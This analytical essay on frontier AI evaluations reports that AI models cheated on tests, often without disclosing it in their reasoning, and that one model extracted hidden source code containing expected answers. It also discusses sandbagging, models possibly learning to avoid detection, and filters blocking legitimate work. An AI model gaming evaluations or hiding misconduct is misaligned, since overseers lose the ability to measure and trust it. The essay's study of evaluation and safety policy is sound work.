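A high score can mislead as well, because models cheat. All five models in AISI's analysis tried to cheat on its hacking tests. According to The Decoder, the rate ranged from 7.8 percent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut that the task forbids or puts out of scope. Asking the models about cheating didn't reliably expose it, and they often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning. AISI therefore reads the transcripts by hand before it publishes a score, which slows the work.

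METR couldn't settle on a score for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated during the evaluation. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) found that Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

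| How METR treats cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

Counting the attempts as failures assumes that Sol couldn't have done those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes assumes that it could, or that finding the loophole is as good as doing the task. Discarding them avoids both assumptions but leaves no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that, by the lowest estimate, Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

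METR considered none of the three figures robust, but it judged from other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared, and from the long-term trend in AI progress, that Sol wasn't far ahead of other leading models. It concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research and that its capability for AI self-improvement was below "Critical", the top level in OpenAI's safety policy.

This is a sensible way to judge a model that is well short of a threshold. METR had reasoned similarly about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, when it estimated the model's time horizon at only 2 hours and 42 minutes. But a trend is a poor guide once the pace changes, and by the autumn METR had found a marked acceleration at Anthropic. Some of the evidence on Sol also came from OpenAI under a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on that evidence, although METR says it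 changed none of its conclusions after OpenAI's review.

METR found it reassuring that Sol cheated fairly openly and that OpenAI caught and reported other incidents, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. A low rate of misconduct is as ambiguous as a low score, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR might therefore worry more if a future model misbehaved much less.

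### Who has to prove what

When test results are this unclear, the decision depends on where the policy places the burden of proof. A policy can require safeguards only once tests show that a model has crossed a threshold, or it can require them until the developer shows with enough confidence that the model is below the threshold.

Suppose a policy required extra safeguards for models with a time horizon above 40 hours. If the safeguards applied only once a model was proven to be above that threshold, Sol would not need them, because even the interval around the 71-hour estimate goes down to 13 hours. If OpenAI instead had to show that Sol was below the threshold to avoid the safeguards, Sol would need them, because two of METR's three estimates are above 40 hours.

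The choice also affects how hard developers try to get good tests. If officials need proof of danger, a developer benefits when its tests are too weak to find any. If the developer has to rule out danger instead, it needs better tests to avoid unnecessary safeguards. The drawback of this second rule is that a developer could have to keep safeguards it doesn't need because nobody has invented a good enough test.

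A simple rule for choosing between the two is to add safeguards when

probability of danger × harm if dangerous > cost of safeguards

Harm here means the harm that the safeguards would prevent. If that harm is 100 and the burden of the safeguards is 5, they are worth adding whenever the probability of danger is above 5 percent. Waiting until danger is 95 percent certain makes sense only if the burden is 95, almost as great as the harm itself. When the harm is large and the burden is small, the rule therefore favours adding safeguards unless danger can be ruled out, which in this example requires 95 percent confidence that there is none.

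A low score may not provide that confidence. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 20 percent probability that a model is dangerous. The test flags 70 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of safe ones, and this model passes. The probability of danger falls to 7.7 percent, still above 5 percent, so the developer should keep the safeguards. If the test caught 90 percent of dangerous models, a pass would reduce the probability to 2.7 percent and the developer could drop them. When a model might be sandbagging, nobody knows whether the test's detection rate is 90 percent, 70 percent or much lower.

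The estimate of harm is the rule's weak point. If harm is 1,000 instead of 100, the safeguards are worth adding at a probability of 0.5 percent. If it is 20, they are worth adding only above 25 percent. No AI-caused pandemic has been recorded that could be used to estimate the harm, so two sensible people could easily differ by a factor of 50. They might agree that a model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, reach opposite decisions, and think they disagreed about the test. If the estimated harm is large enough, the rule would also justify almost any expense even when the chance of danger is very small.

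### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic applied the ruling-out standard when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its policy groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and ASL-3 safeguards are for models that could substantially help someone obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In internal tests, Opus 4 was better than earlier models at advising novices on biological weapons. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Anthropic added the ASL-3 safeguards as a "precautionary and provisional action" because it couldn't clearly rule out the risk, though it hadn't established that the model needed them.

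The safeguards included stronger security against theft of the model and AI systems that watch conversations for weapons-related content. Anthropic could remove them if later tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. That is a good reason to act early, since a company can remove a filter more easily than it can recover a stolen model. The possible harm is also so large that even a small probability of it justifies a filter. Kaplan, the Anthropic scientist, told TIME that the company's modelling suggested someone might be able to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu with AI help.

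Anthropic also said it had ruled out that Opus 4 needed the next level, ASL-4, but this was harder for outsiders to assess. In 2023, Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, including the tests that would give early warning. By 2025 its policy included general capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not those detailed tests. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 version outdated and said a later revision had changed how the levels work. That may be a reasonable way to run a new policy, but ruling out a level means little unless people know what evidence would have shown that the model had reached it. Obsolete points out that Anthropic judges its own compliance.

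### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" ratings

OpenAI has similarly rated some models "High" as a precaution under its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. In July 2025, for example, it applied the safeguards for "High" biological risk to ChatGPT agent, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

GPT-6 Astra is a more informative case because the doubt was later resolved. In August 2026, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached "Critical" for hacking, and this doubt was one reason for its two-week training pause. By the time Astra launched in September, OpenAI had rated it "Critical". If OpenAI had waited for proof, its staff would have worked with the model under weaker controls for several more weeks. However, OpenAI made both judgements itself. One confirmed suspicion also doesn't show how often such suspicions are right,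 and companies have little reason to check whether an old model deserved its precautionary "High".

### Anthropic's twofold threshold

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a rate of progress rather than a test score. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that Anthropic reaches it when AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

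In its August report, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached this point. thezvi notes that Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5-fold in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5. That figure doesn't prove a twofold speedup or rule one out.

The confidence interval around METR's November estimate of 1.9 ran from 1.5 to 2.8, which included the threshold of 2. If this interval is read as a range of probabilities, the chance that the true figure was above 2 is roughly 35 to 55 percent, depending on the shape of the distribution. A company could truthfully say that the threshold had not been met if it required proof of a crossing, but not if it had to rule one out. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report and Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed the threshold.

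Anthropic soon moved towards her view. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, follows the change through the documents for its share sale. An amended prospectus said Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold, and a second amendment on 10 November said it had met it. Anthropic based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, said Anthropic didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

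Zinner argues that both documents can be right, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading. That seems correct, and the forward-looking judgement is more useful. Measuring a rate of progress takes months of data from several models, so a developer that waits for proof will find out some time after it has passed the threshold. Better security and monitoring would be useful even if the true speedup were 1.8, so acting early has relatively little downside.

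A model can cross the early-warning threshold without being dangerous. METR rated the risk from Anthropic's July models as low even though it thought they might have crossed the threshold.

### The case against precaution

Safeguards can block legitimate work, as the filters on Anthropic's Fable 5 did with some security work. A developer that holds back a model altogether loses sales and deprives people of whatever good the model could do. A wrong decision to hold back is also harder to notice than a wrong decision to release, because nobody can point to a discovery that wasn't made or software that wasn't repaired.

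False alarms add to the losses from acting on unclear results. Suppose 5 of every 100 models are dangerous, and a test flags 90 percent of the dangerous ones and 30 percent of the safe ones. It will flag about 33 models, 28 or 29 of them safe, so a flagged model has about a 14 percent chance of being dangerous. If a dangerous model would cause 100 units of harm, the expected harm from each flagged model is about 14 units. Adding safeguards to every flagged model is still worthwhile at a loss of 5 units each, but withholding them all at a loss of 20 units each is not. Precautions should therefore be judged separately, because weak evidence can justify a filter or tighter security without justifying a ban on release.

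A threshold may also stop distinguishing between models. If evaluators can never rule out sandbagging, a strict developer can never rule out danger in any capable model, so every new model gets the same high rating. The rating then no longer helps people decide which models need the most attention. A developer may respond by changing the threshold. Anthropic's August risk report lists updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. An update can fix a bad definition, but frequent updates make it hard for outsiders to tell whether the models became safer or the standard became looser.

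Another reason for the regulator to be wary of the phrase "cannot rule out" is that a company that is late with a product can use it as easily as one that is worried about safety. But the regulator shouldn't treat a false alarm as proof of bad faith. If a developer holds back models that each have a 14 percent chance of being dangerous, about six in seven will turn out to be harmless, even if its caution was sincere.

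These objections are reasons to match the response to the strength of the evidence, and to set a date on which the developer has to test again and either keep or remove the safeguards. They don't justify going back to requiring proof, because tests of current models are so often unclear.

### What forecasters count

Forecasters face the same uncertainty, but they also have to decide what counts as a model's arrival. Suppose a question asks whether a developer will have "publicly announced" a model above some level of ability by the end of the year. A forecaster thinks there is an 80 percent chance that such a model will exist by then and, if it does, a 50 percent chance that the developer will announce it in time. The forecaster should answer 40 percent. A reader who takes this as the probability that the model will exist will think it half as likely as the forecaster does.

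Scoring rewards forecasters for answering the question as worded. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. If the forecaster's two estimates are right, answering 40 percent gives an average score of 0.24, while answering 80 percent gives 0.40. Good forecasters therefore learn to predict announcements. This is reasonable, but if developers start holding models back for longer, the forecasts will fall even though developers are building models just as fast.

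The wording of a question can reverse its result. For example, a forecasting question might have asked whether Anthropic would have a model better than any public one by the end of July 2026. If the question required a public announcement, Model 2 wouldn't have counted, because Anthropic's report on it came out in mid-August. If it required only a finished training run, the answer would have been yes, but the organisers might not have known this until November, when METR reported that training had finished in July. If they had settled on "no" at the deadline for lack of evidence, the better-informed forecasters would have received worse scores.

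Asking whether a model exists, rather than whether it has been announced, only partly solves the problem, because the answer will still be recorded as "no" if the model stays secret. Organisers could ask both questions and wait a year or two before settling the one about existence. Even then, the scores would be least reliable for the developers that disclose least.

Trend lines have a similar weakness. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how METR drew a line through the time horizons of models released over six years and extended it into the future. If every developer waits three months before releasing a model, plotting models by release date moves the line three months to the right without changing its slope. A forecaster using this line gets the pace right but is three months behind on what exists inside the companies.

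A changing release delay also distorts the apparent pace of progress. If developers go from waiting two months to waiting six over two years, models they finished 24 months apart come out 28 months apart, and progress appears only 86 percent as fast as it is. If the delay later shrinks, progress will appear to speed up even though the pace of development hasn't changed.

Models that are never released have a different effect, which depends on why the developer withheld them. If developers withhold their strongest models, a line through the best public models will be too low. Withholding disappointing models will hardly move that line, but it will make an average over all public models too high. At Anthropic, leaving out the newer, unreleased models made the acceleration look slightly smaller. Forecasters can't assume the same correction applies to other companies, whose unreleased models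 might include more failures.

GPT-5.6 Sol would be hard to place on a trend line even if its date were known exactly. An estimate of 11.3 hours would put it below Claude Mythos, an older model, and suggest that progress had paused, while an estimate of more than 270 hours would suggest an enormous leap. A forecaster could plot all three of METR's estimates, or leave Sol out and explain why. Plotting only the 11.3 hours because it comes from METR's usual method could produce a flat stretch that reflects how METR scored the cheating.
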